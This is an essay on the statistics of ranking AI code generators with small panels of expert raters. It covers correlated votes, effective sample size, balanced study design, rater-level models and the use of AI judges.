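Three hundred votes from five engineers, who each compare two models on 60 requests, carry less information than one vote each from 300 engineers. An engineer who likes heavily commented code will keep preferring the model that writes more comments, so their tenth vote partly repeats the first nine. The earlier calculations of how many votes it takes to tell two models apart treated every vote as independent, which can make an inconclusive study look decisive when the panel is small.

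### How much votes by the same person overlap

The intra-rater correlation, ρ, measures how much two votes by the same rater resemble each other beyond what the models' quality explains. It is 0 if every rater has the same chance of preferring model A, and 1 if each rater always votes for the same model, even if raters differ on which one. Near an even split, ρ = 0.05 means raters' long-run shares of votes for A have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. One expert might prefer A in 61% of comparisons and another in 39%.

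Suppose a study has *n* votes, with *m* from each rater. Each vote is correlated with *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of A's share by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For five raters with 60 votes each and ρ = 0.05, the effective number of votes is 300/3.95, or about 76. More votes from the same raters can't raise it above the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 100 here.

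| ρ | Spread of raters' true shares | Effective votes, 60 from each of five raters | Effective votes, 600 from each | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 300 | 3,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 189 | 429 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 76 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 16 points | 43 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 22 points | 23 | 25 | 25 |

At ρ = 0.05, collecting ten times as many votes from the same five people adds only 21 effective votes. With 300 independent votes, a team could detect a gap of about 66 rating points with 90% power. With 76 effective votes, the smallest gap it could detect with the same power is about 136 points, and at the ceiling of 100 effective votes it is still about 117.

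Lee gives a version of this formula that puts all the votes in one group, as if a single person had cast them. The votes are then equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent votes, however many are collected. A comparison that needs 1,051 independent votes would need 1,174 if ρ were 0.0001, and no number would be enough if ρ were 0.001.

ρ depends on both the raters and the models, so a team can't look it up in advance. The same engineers might agree closely when two models differ mainly in how often their code works, but disagree when the models differ mainly in style.

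### Five raters with 60 votes each

Suppose the five engineers cast 60 votes each and prefer model A in 27, 30, 36, 42 and 45 of them. Together they prefer A in 180 of 300 votes, or 60%. If the votes were independent and the models equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 2,000 studies (p ≈ 0.0005).

The alternative is to treat each rater as one observation. The five shares are 45%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 75%, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 12.7 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 5.7 points, so the average is about 1.75 standard errors above 50%.

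That would fall short of the usual limit of 1.96, and the right limit here is even higher. The team estimated the spread from only five raters, so the estimate could easily be too small. The *t* distribution allows for this. Five raters give it four degrees of freedom, which puts the limit at 2.78.

| | All votes pooled | Tested across raters |
|---|---|---|
| A's share | 60% | 60% |
| Test result | *z* ≈ 3.46 | *t* ≈ 1.75, 4 degrees of freedom |
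| p-value | 0.0005 | 0.15 |
| 95% interval for the share | 54% to 66% | 44% to 76% |
| 95% interval for A's lead | +31 to +112 points | −40 to +200 points |

The raters seem to differ. If all five had the same 60% preference for A, chance would give their shares a standard deviation of about 6 points, half the observed value. A spread as large as the observed one would then occur only about three times in a thousand. The estimated ρ is about 0.05, so the effective number of votes is again about 75.

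With a spread of 6 points instead, the same 60% average would have given *t* ≈ 3.5 and p ≈ 0.02, so five raters can produce a significant result if they largely agree. But if they differ as much as these five, thousands of votes from each would only lower the p-value from 0.15 to about 0.11, assuming their average stayed at 60%.

A simpler test, the sign test, ignores the size of each rater's preference and counts how many raters favour each model. If the models are equal, five raters will all favour the same one with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625. So even five unanimous raters cannot reach the 5% level, but six can, because the probability falls to 0.031.

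Removing a dissenting rater is especially harmful in a panel this small. Without the engineer who preferred A in only 27 of 60 votes, A's share rises to 64% and the pooled p-value falls to about 0.00002. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of chat answers. The researchers left out the person who agreed least with the others and scored AI judges against the remaining 600 verdicts. That person may have been careless, or may have held a view that many other people share.

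### These five people, or experts like them

Pooling the votes estimates what these five experts prefer, because it treats the raters as fixed. Testing across raters treats the five as a sample, so it estimates what experts like them prefer.

If the five engineers are the firm's whole programming staff and will be the only users of the tool, the firm needs to estimate only how those five would vote on further requests, not how other engineers would. A's share of their votes is probably between 54% and 66%.

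Even then, the average may not be the best basis for a decision. The engineer who preferred A in 45 of 60 votes clearly prefers it, with an interval of 64% to 86%. The engineer who chose A in 27 of 60 votes has an interval of 32% to 58%, and may well prefer B. If licences allow it, the firm could let each engineer choose.

A firm with 80 engineers, only five of whom voted, needs the second answer, as does anyone who publishes a ranking as advice to other programmers. Under that answer, the data are compatible with anything from a slight preference for B to a large one for A. The *t*-test also assumes that the five resemble a random sample of the people the ranking is for. Five volunteers from the same web team may share habits that the rest of the company doesn't, and it's impossible to tell this from their votes.

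*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) is an extreme case. It studies labelling passages of text by topic, which social scientists also call coding, and reports p-values and confidence intervals based on 801 decisive blind comparisons, apparently all by one expert. These figures may describe that expert's preferences well, but they can't show how much experts differ, and neither could more votes from the same person.

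### When everyone judges the same requests

Prompts cause the same problem. If model A's program crashes on one request, all five raters will probably vote against it, and the five votes mostly record one event. When *k* raters each judge the same *m* requests, the effective number of votes is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho_r+(k-1)\rho_p}$$

Here ρ<sub>r</sub> is the correlation between votes by the same rater and ρ<sub>p</sub> the correlation between votes on the same prompt. If five raters each vote on the same 60 requests, with ρ<sub>r</sub> = 0.05 and ρ<sub>p</sub> = 0.2, their 300 votes carry about as much information as 63 independent votes. If the firm cares only about these five engineers, it can leave out the rater term, but the 300 votes are still equivalent to only about 167 independent ones.

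A prompt correlation of 0.2 isn't extreme. Near an even split, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points in win rate from prompt to prompt. In Lee's analysis of MT-Bench, the standard deviation for a typical pair was about 26 points (a variance of 0.066), though some of that may be ordinary voting noise.

Lee also checked whether correlated votes had made the Chatbot Arena results look more precise than they were, and found almost no effect. But the check grouped votes by prompt, and over 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, too few to measure correlation within the group. Lee didn't group the votes by rater, so the result doesn't justify treating 60 votes by one engineer as independent.

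### How far expert programmers disagree

The largest body of evidence on disagreement about code comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt study *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. Its 73 experts, who had backgrounds in software engineering and had passed a qualification test, compared 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

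The researchers reported no standard agreement coefficient because they regard these preferences as subjective, but they did publish the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair.

| How the snippets differed | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|
| Amount of commenting | 1.93 |
| Division into functions and modules | 1.81 |
| Computational complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
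| All pairs | 1.74 |

Two people who chose ratings completely at random would differ by 1.94 on average. On commenting, then, the experts were about as far apart as random choices would have put them. (A better baseline would shuffle the experts' actual ratings, and it could be higher or lower than 1.94.)

Experts also disagreed about efficiency, which seems less a matter of taste. In one pair, both programs chose items to fit a weight limit. The first tried every combination, which becomes impractical as the number of items grows, and the second used a much faster method. One expert slightly preferred the fast program, and the other two preferred the slow one. Those two may have had a good reason, because the slow program listed the chosen items, as the task required, while the fast one returned only their total value.

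Raters in an arena should usually disagree less than this, because the Darmstadt pairs differed only in style, whereas two models' programs often differ in whether they work.

Experts can disagree even on factual questions. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), experts sorted 60 comments that AI tools had made on code into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Depending on the pair, two experts gave the same answer 48% to 75% of the time. Whether a comment points to a real bug is a factual question, but answering it can take a lot of work.

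Raters can disagree on many single votes even when ρ is low. Two engineers could each prefer model A 60% of the time and still disagree on almost half of all requests, but those disagreements would average out. A rater's taste distorts the ranking when it repeatedly favours the same model, for instance because A always writes more comments than B.

In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which ranks models by the research ideas they propose, most disagreements between experts seem to have averaged out. Experts agreed on only 56.8% of the comparisons that at least two of them had judged. Yet when the researchers recalculated the leaderboard from random halves of the panel, the results had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Some of that correlation is automatic, because each half's votes are also in the full ranking, but it still suggests that the order didn't depend on a few people.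 The Darmstadt ratings can't show whether the same is true for code, because they were given to snippets, not to competing models.

### Two small panels re-read

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professional creatives to judge AI-made images, videos, desktop apps and web pages. The total of about 15,000 judgments includes written comments and scores, and covers five kinds of work. Five web designers compared code from four models for landing pages, the pages that visitors to a website see first. Each designer judged six prompts at each of three stages: a first idea, a mockup and a final refinement. They made six blind comparisons per prompt, so each stage had 180 votes.

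A Bradley–Terry fit turned the votes into ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 led in the first and third stages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led in the second. Hopkins and colleagues see the changes in the lead as evidence that designers want different things at different stages.

Each model took part in 90 comparisons per stage, or 18 per designer. We can't repeat the test from the five-rater example without each designer's results, but we can calculate how closely the designers would have had to agree for the leader's share to be significantly above one half.

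| Stage | Leader | Share of its 90 comparisons won | Largest spread between designers at which this is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 24 points |
| Mockup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15 points |
| Refinement | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 8 points |

With 18 comparisons each, designers with identical preferences would typically show a spread of about 12 points by chance. Claude's 80% would therefore remain significant even with fairly large differences in taste, while Gemini's 69% would do so only with small ones. Claude's 60% in the last stage probably wouldn't be significant even if all five designers had the same taste. These tests compare the leader only with the average of its three rivals, which is easier to beat than the runner-up.

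The designers' agreement also looks weaker given how small the panel was. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48 for the first stage, 0.29 for the second and 0.33 for the third. Five people ranking the models at random would produce an average *W* of 0.2.

It seems clear that these designers liked Claude's first drafts, but the change of leader between the second and third stages could be chance. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the small group limits the statistical significance of their results. They also argue that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste. If so, five other designers could produce a different ranking without anyone making a mistake.

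The description of the released vote file lists the prompt, the two models, the choice and the evaluator's skill, but no identifier for the evaluator. If that description is complete, outsiders could group the votes by prompt but not by evaluator.

Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, collected 2,696 blind votes on six video generators from seven people. Three of them cast 750 votes each, about 83% of the total, so the panel is equivalent to about four people voting equally often. The researchers calculated confidence intervals, most of them about ±20 points, by resampling individual votes as if each came from a different person.

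If ρ were only 0.01, the intervals should be about ±35 points, and if it were 0.05, nearly ±70. The 54-point gap between the second and third models would barely be significant at ρ = 0.01 and would be well within the uncertainty at 0.05, although Inbasekar and colleagues call the division into top, middle and bottom tiers unambiguous. The last model, 107 points behind the next-lowest, would probably stay last.

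Most of their annotators' disagreements seem to come from stable differences in judgment rather than carelessness. One annotator, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, whereas two different annotators agreed only 66.9% of the time. This explanation assumes that the other annotators were equally consistent. Determining whether the differences in judgment repeatedly favoured particular models, and so raised ρ, would require each annotator's results.

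The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty, because all the votes concerned the same 50 prompts. When Inbasekar and colleagues had an AI model judge the same videos, they resampled prompts instead of votes and got intervals of about ±65 points. The AI ranking used only 750 results, but that alone would widen an interval of ±20 points to about ±38.

### When a few experts are better than a crowd

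An expert's vote can still be worth more than a casual visitor's, because a careful vote contains less noise. Suppose experts prefer the better model 65% of the time because they notice its rival's bugs, while casual visitors prefer it 55% of the time. The experts' margin over an even split is 15 points, three times the visitors' 5. Since the number of votes needed to tell the models apart falls with the square of the margin, each independent expert vote is worth nine visitors' votes. The five engineers' 76 effective votes would then match about 680 visitors who voted once each.

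If the shares were 60% and 57% instead, the same panel would match only about 155 visitors. The leading models on Arena's front-end list each have thousands of votes, so a small panel can't be as precise unless its members notice a lot that visitors miss.

Some evidence suggests that one expert's votes can produce a ranking close to a full panel's. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns visual appeal, a ranking from a single expert's pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts. The panel's ranking included that expert's own votes, which would raise the correlation.

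However, careful voting can't fully make up for having few experts. Suppose half of every rater's votes were random clicks. A true preference of 60% would show up as 55%, and the differences between raters would also shrink by half. Removing the random clicks would double both the lead over 50% and the differences between raters, so the ratio between them would stay the same. Careful experts each need to cast fewer votes, but once the differences between experts are the main source of uncertainty, only adding more experts will help. MT-bench, whose expert-based ranking was relatively hard to overturn, had 58 experts.

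How often experts agree also depends on the kind of task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but only 0.35 for the arts. A small panel judging code is likely to be most useful when the experts can check a definite requirement, and least useful when they choose between two attractive layouts.

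Experts also need a way to test what they judge. The annotators in *WebCoder* (2026) had front-end experience, but they judged web apps from screenshots. They disagreed mainly about questions such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly, which nobody can confirm without using the app. Expertise also doesn't always change the verdict. The two programmers who rejudged BigCodeArena's comparisons mostly agreed with the original voters.

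The case for experts is strongest when the crowd can't see the fault. Suppose model B builds prettier sites than model A but stores users' passwords unprotected, and 60% of visitors prefer B. Polling more visitors wouldn't correct this. Security engineers who read the code would probably all reject B's sites, whatever their taste in design. Five unanimous votes would still fall short of significance on a sign test, but the engineers could show the firm the exposed passwords.

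## Designing and reporting a study with few raters

Suppose a firm wants to rank four code generators and can pay for 300 votes from professional programmers. The results will depend largely on choices it makes before anyone votes, such as how many people to ask and how many models to test. The calculations below use the same correlations as the earlier examples, 0.05 between votes by the same rater and 0.2 between votes on the same request.

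The firm should first decide how large a gap would change its choice. If it would switch tools only for a model that wins about 64 of every 100 decisive votes, the smallest gap worth detecting is 100 rating points. A firm that cares about 20-point gaps needs thousands of votes and shouldn't run this study.

The next step is a pilot of 20 or 30 votes. To save the experts' votes for the real study, two people from the organising team can cast these, on requests that the real study won't use. The pilot will show whether the programs start, whether comments in the code give away the model's name, how long a vote takes and roughly how often people call a tie, but it is too small to measure the gaps between models. If one model's programs fail on half the requests, the firm can drop that model now.

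### More raters with fewer votes each

If all 300 votes went to one pair of models, the firm could split them among raters in several ways:

| Raters | Votes each | Effective votes | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 76 | 40 points | ±111 |
| 10 | 30 | 122 | 31 points | ±71 |
| 15 | 20 | 154 | 28 points | ±60 |
| 30 | 10 | 207 | 24 points | ±49 |

Thirty raters are better than five because each person's taste affects only a thirtieth of the votes, and because the firm can use 30 people instead of five to estimate how much raters differ. The larger sample lowers the *t*-test's limit from 2.78 standard errors to 2.05.

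In a four-model study, each rater's votes are spread over six pairs of models, so one person's taste has less effect on any single rating gap. The margin of error is still about ±75 points with thirty raters, compared with ±135 with five.

Thirty programmers may be hard to find, and each needs instructions and some practice. Twenty raters with 15 votes each is a reasonable compromise.

### A balanced schedule

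In a balanced design, every rater sees every pair of models equally often, and each model appears equally often on the left and on the right. One rater's taste then can't affect some pairs more than others, and a habit of choosing the left-hand program doesn't favour any model.

Four models make six pairs, so 12 of each rater's 15 votes can cover every pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time. Twenty raters cast 240 such votes, 40 on each pair. With 40 requests, the firm can use a simple rotation to have each pair judged exactly once on each request. The first rater judges A against B on requests 1 and 21, A against C on requests 2 and 22, and so on through the six pairs. The second rater starts with requests 2 and 22, and the twentieth with 20 and 40. Each rater sees the 12 comparisons in random order.

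Forty requests are enough here. The firm needs 160 programs, and the standard error of a rating gap is about 49 points when a quarter of the votes are ties. Using a new request for every vote would lower the standard error only to 47 points and require 480 programs. Using just ten requests would raise it to 65 points.

Each rater's other three votes are checks. Two are on comparisons that another rater has also judged, which gives 40 pairs of votes for measuring agreement. The third repeats one of the rater's own comparisons near the end of the session, with the sides swapped. If 17 of the 20 repeats match, the panel's consistency is about 85%, though it could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. One repeat per rater is too few to show whether a particular person is careless.

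Repeated comparisons shouldn't count twice in the ranking. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people rated clips of attempted tasks. The study left 18 repeat showings out of its main results and used them only to measure reliability.

Other details of the display can be randomized. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked eight psychiatric clinicians to rate possible answers to questions about patient care. Their software shuffled the answers, started each rating slider at a random position, and made clinicians move every slider before continuing. A code study could likewise require raters to open both programs before the voting buttons appear.

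### Ties and when to stop

Raters should be able to call a tie or say that both programs are bad. If a quarter of them truly can't choose, forcing them to pick adds random votes, which would pull a 60% share of the votes down to 57.5%. The study would have a third more votes to analyse but would still lose about a quarter of its information, because the margin would be smaller. Forcing a choice makes sense only if raters who call ties usually have a slight preference. The firm should also decide in advance how the analysis will treat ties.

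The study should also fix the number of votes in advance. If a team tests for a difference after each 20% of the planned votes and stops at the first significant result, it will find a false difference between two equal models about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

Some rules allow a study to stop early. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes one that keeps the chance of stopping and naming the worse model below a chosen limit, however often the team checks the results. The rule works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with one dollar and, before each vote, stakes part of their money on A at even odds. If A is no better than B, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence that A is better. A second bettor backs B in the same way, and the study stops when either reaches 20 dollars. If A wins 60% of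 votes and each stake is a fifth of the bettor's money, the study ends after about 150 votes on average, though some studies run much longer.

But this guarantee assumes that earlier votes don't help predict the next one on a given request, and they do when the same engineer casts ten in a row. The rule therefore suits a study in which each vote comes from a new person. For 20 raters with 15 votes each, fixing the total number of votes in advance is safer.

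### Testing fewer models

With this plan, the firm has only a 50% chance of detecting the 100-point gap it cares about. It could look for more money, but testing fewer models often costs less. The table keeps the 20 raters, 240 ranking votes and 160 programs, and assumes that a quarter of the votes are ties.

| Models | Requests | 95% margin of error | Gap detected 90% of the time | Chance of detecting 100 points |
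|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | ±103 | About 170 | 49% |
| 3 | About 53 | ±88 | About 145 | 62% |
| 2 | 80 | ±70 | About 115 | 81% |

These figures are for a single planned comparison, so they need no correction if the firm tests only two models. If it tests all six pairs of four models and corrects for multiple comparisons, the chance of detecting any particular 100-point gap falls to about 20%.

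A buyer can usually eliminate some candidates without any votes, using price, licence terms and a few automatic tests. Buyers also rarely need to know which model came third and which came fourth.

### Resampling whole raters

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole raters instead of single votes. For this study, each resample draws 20 raters with replacement and keeps all their votes. A rater drawn twice counts twice, so the spread of the results includes the differences between raters.

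In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated AI judges whose judgments were correlated because several judges saw the same prompts. 95% intervals that ignored this correlation contained the true value only 83–84% of the time, while those that grouped the judgments by prompt contained it 94–95% of the time.

Bootstrapping by resampling raters gives intervals that are too narrow when there are very few raters. In the earlier example of five engineers with 60 votes each, the *t*-test gave an interval of 44% to 76% for A's share. Resampling those engineers gives about 50% to 70%, which makes A's lead look nearly significant. The bootstrap slightly underestimates the spread between engineers and doesn't adjust for estimating it from only five people.

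| Raters | Bootstrap interval's width, relative to the *t* interval | Approximate coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 12 | 85% | 91% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |

There is no sharp cut-off for how many raters the bootstrap needs. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) gives 20 observations as a typical minimum and calls 13 "arguably small". With fewer than about a dozen raters, it is better to calculate one result per rater and run a *t*-test on those results, with a sign test as a check.

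The analyst may also want the intervals to account for the choice of requests. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a method that resamples both items and raters with replacement, for data in which every rater rates every item. In a sparse schedule like this one, where most comparisons have a single vote, the method tends to make the intervals too wide because it counts ordinary voting noise more than once.

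A reader can make a rough correction even when a study publishes only totals. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study on another subject, reported 670 results from 52 prompts, but the individual judgments were no longer available. It calculated the interval as if there were only 52 results, which made the interval about 3.6 times as wide. The same correction would treat 300 votes by five people as a sample of five.

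### Giving each rater their own preferences

A Bradley–Terry model can also include the differences between raters. Each rater *r* gets a personal deviation $u_{ri}$ from the panel's strength for model *i*:

$$\log\frac{P_r(i \text{ beats } j)}{P_r(j \text{ beats } i)} = (\theta_i+u_{ri})-(\theta_j+u_{rj})+s\,b, \qquad u_{ri}\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $b$ is the panel's preference for the left side, and $s$ is 1 if model *i* is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The number τ measures how much raters differ. An intra-rater correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a τ of about 0.32, or 55 rating points per model.

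The model pulls each rater's estimate toward the panel's average, more strongly when the rater has cast few votes. Suppose the panel prefers A 60% of the time. An engineer who chose A in 27 of 60 votes (45%) gets an estimate of about 49%. An engineer who chose A in 5 of 12 votes (42%) gets about 53%, because 12 votes are weak evidence of one person's preference.

Lamparth and colleagues used a different version for their clinicians:

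$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\gamma_a+\alpha_a(\beta_i-\beta_j)]}}$$

The slope $\alpha_a$ measures how strongly clinician *a* separates good answers from bad ones, and $\gamma_a$ is a personal offset. They assumed that most differences between the clinicians were legitimate, for instance because some had stricter standards. Their model suits strict and lenient judges who broadly agree on the order. Because they kept every slope between 0.5 and 2, it can't represent an expert who would reverse that order. Personal deviations for each code generator can represent such an expert.

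These models take more work to check than a *t*-test. Fang and colleagues write that much of the statistical theory for effects of individual raters has yet to be worked out. With 20 raters, their ratings should at least resemble those from a plain fit. If they don't, the firm needs to find out why before it publishes either set.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Other methods estimate how reliable each person is and give some votes more weight. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that rater *r* follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability $q_r$ and otherwise flips a coin:

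$$P_r(i \text{ beats } j) = q_r\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}+\frac{1-q_r}{2}$$

The strengths λ and the reliabilities *q* are estimated together, in alternating steps, until they settle. This can help a lot with a careless crowd. In one set of votes on compressed images from unscreened raters, the method found the reference ranking's top model in 61% of resamples, compared with 24% for a similar model without reliabilities. On another set, from just five careful raters, both found the top model every time. (Two of the researchers worked for a company that sells such rankings, which also paid for the study that supplied the unscreened votes.)

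An older method, Crowd-BT, also assigns each rater a reliability, but assumes that an unreliable vote is the reverse of the model's prediction. Aczel and colleagues found that the version they tested did not produce stable estimates with only one or two raters. Their own method needs several raters with several votes each to distinguish between raters.

Both methods measure a rater's reliability by agreement with the other raters, which is risky in a small panel. Suppose four engineers prefer A in 80% of their votes because its sites look better. The fifth, a security specialist, prefers A in only 20% because A stores passwords unprotected. If all votes count equally, A wins 68% of them and leads by 131 points. A method that treats the specialist's votes as random effectively ignores them, and A's lead grows to about 241 points. Crowd-BT could go further and count the specialist's votes against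 A as evidence for A.

The firm should therefore set its rules for excluding people before the study and base them on something other than agreement with other voters, such as failing to open the programs or preferring one that doesn't start. Repeating several comparisons also helps, because a careless voter will often contradict their earlier votes, while a specialist usually won't. If anyone is excluded, the report should give the ranking with and without their votes.

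### When a habit looks like poor judgment

A rater who often picks the left-hand program can look unable to tell good programs from bad. Liu and colleagues show in their work on AI judges that swapping the sides doesn't fix this problem.

Suppose a judge with no side preference would choose the better of two programs 64% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 100 Elo points. A judge that picks the first of two equally good programs 90% of the time would choose the better program of this pair 94% of the time when that program comes first, but only 17% of the time when it comes second. If each program comes first equally often, the average is about 55%, and the apparent gap shrinks to 37 points.

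If *D* is the judge's chance of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of choosing the second, leaving position out of the model multiplies the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality by about

$$1-D^2$$

In the example, *D* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves 36% of the true sensitivity.

In real data, the reductions for 15 AI judges closely followed this formula. Adding a position term nearly doubled the estimated sensitivity of one judge, Llama-4-Scout, from 0.36 to 0.67. In three of the four datasets, it also changed which three judges looked least sensitive. In MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1, which matched the order from human votes.

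The arithmetic is the same for people, although their side preferences may be weaker. A study should therefore balance which program appears on each side, record the placement for each vote, and include side in the model. Twelve votes are too few to measure one person's side preference accurately, so a small study should estimate a common preference and allow only modest individual differences from it.

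### What prior assumptions add

Bayesian methods combine the votes with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before anyone votes. If A beats B in 9 of 10 votes, a fit that uses only the votes puts A 382 points ahead. If an analyst assumes that most gaps between current models are modest, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 100 points, the estimate falls to about 128 points. With a typical size of 300 points, it is about 293.

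The data matter more as votes accumulate. If A wins 90 of 100, the two priors give about 299 and 368 points.

A prior is also useful for the differences between raters. With only five raters, software can easily estimate τ as zero and treat all the votes as independent. A prior based on earlier panels can prevent this. But since it may largely determine the width of the interval, the report should state the prior and show the result under at least one reasonable alternative. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues reported that removing the limits on their clinicians' slopes and offsets didn't significantly change the results.

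### Adding AI judges to a small panel

An AI judge can compare thousands of programs at little cost, and expert votes can correct its average bias. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference. Suppose the experts pick model A in 57% of 300 comparisons, and an AI judge picks A in 62% of the same ones. If the judge then picks A in 65% of 3,000 further comparisons, subtracting the 5-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

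How much it helps depends on the correlation *c* between the judge's votes and the experts'. With unlimited AI votes, the expert votes can be worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-c^2}$$

times as many. Near an even split, a judge that agrees with 75% of expert votes has a correlation of 0.5, so 300 votes become worth at most 400. At 80% agreement they are worth about 470. A judge can't do much better than this if experts themselves agree only about 80% of the time.

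Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the gain can't exceed a factor of two when the judge is right no more often than the tested model succeeds. They also show that high agreement alone doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that is right 95% of the time can rank two close models in the wrong order if its errors favour one of them.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested a method that adjusts how much to rely on an AI judge. They simulated 10,000 human votes with another AI model and added AI judgments on 30,000 more prompts. This narrowed the intervals by 19%, about as much as 50% more votes would have. For at least one pair of models, intervals from the AI judge alone never contained the true gap, because the estimate was biased and the extra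 votes narrowed the intervals around it.

A small panel gains less from AI votes, because they don't add experts. With five raters casting 60 votes each, about three quarters of the variance comes from differences between raters. Even if the AI judge halved the remaining variance, the standard error would fall by only 6%. With 30 raters casting ten votes each, it would fall by 18%.

A judge shouldn't come from the same company as any candidate. Liu and colleagues show that if all the judges and candidates come from the same two companies, researchers can't use the votes to separate a judge's bias toward its own company's models from real differences in quality. Adding a judge from a third company can help separate the two.

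Some methods can also rate a new model from AI votes before any person has judged it. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses past comparisons to learn how each AI judge's preferences relate to people's. Such a rating might help a firm choose which models to test, but the new model may have faults that the judge has never had to assess.

### What to report

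A reader needs enough detail to repeat the main calculation:

- the exact model versions and settings, and any instructions added to the requests
- how the firm recruited the raters, and how many votes each one cast
- the number of votes for each pair of models, and how often each model was on each side
- every rater's wins, losses and ties for each pair, under an anonymous label
- the number of ties and "both bad" votes, and how the analysis treated them
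- the requests, or their types and number if the text is confidential
- the interval for each important gap, and whether the analyst resampled votes, raters or requests
- the stopping rule, any excluded votes or people, any priors, and any use of AI judges

The per-rater results matter most because they let a reader test whether the lead depends on one person, even if the original analysis treated every vote as independent. The report should also state when the data don't allow the planned analysis. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* normally resampled whole tasks, but one of its benchmarks had only two tasks, so it resampled clips there and reported the change.

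The summary should give the lead and its uncertainty together. If the 20-rater study found a small lead, the firm could write, "Model A was rated 45 points above model B, but the 95% interval runs from −58 to +148, so we can't say which one our engineers would prefer."

A team could report a large lead this way: "Our engineers preferred model A to model B by 180 Elo points (95% interval 77 to 283). The lead remained significant after correction for all six comparisons, and leaving out any one engineer did not change the order."
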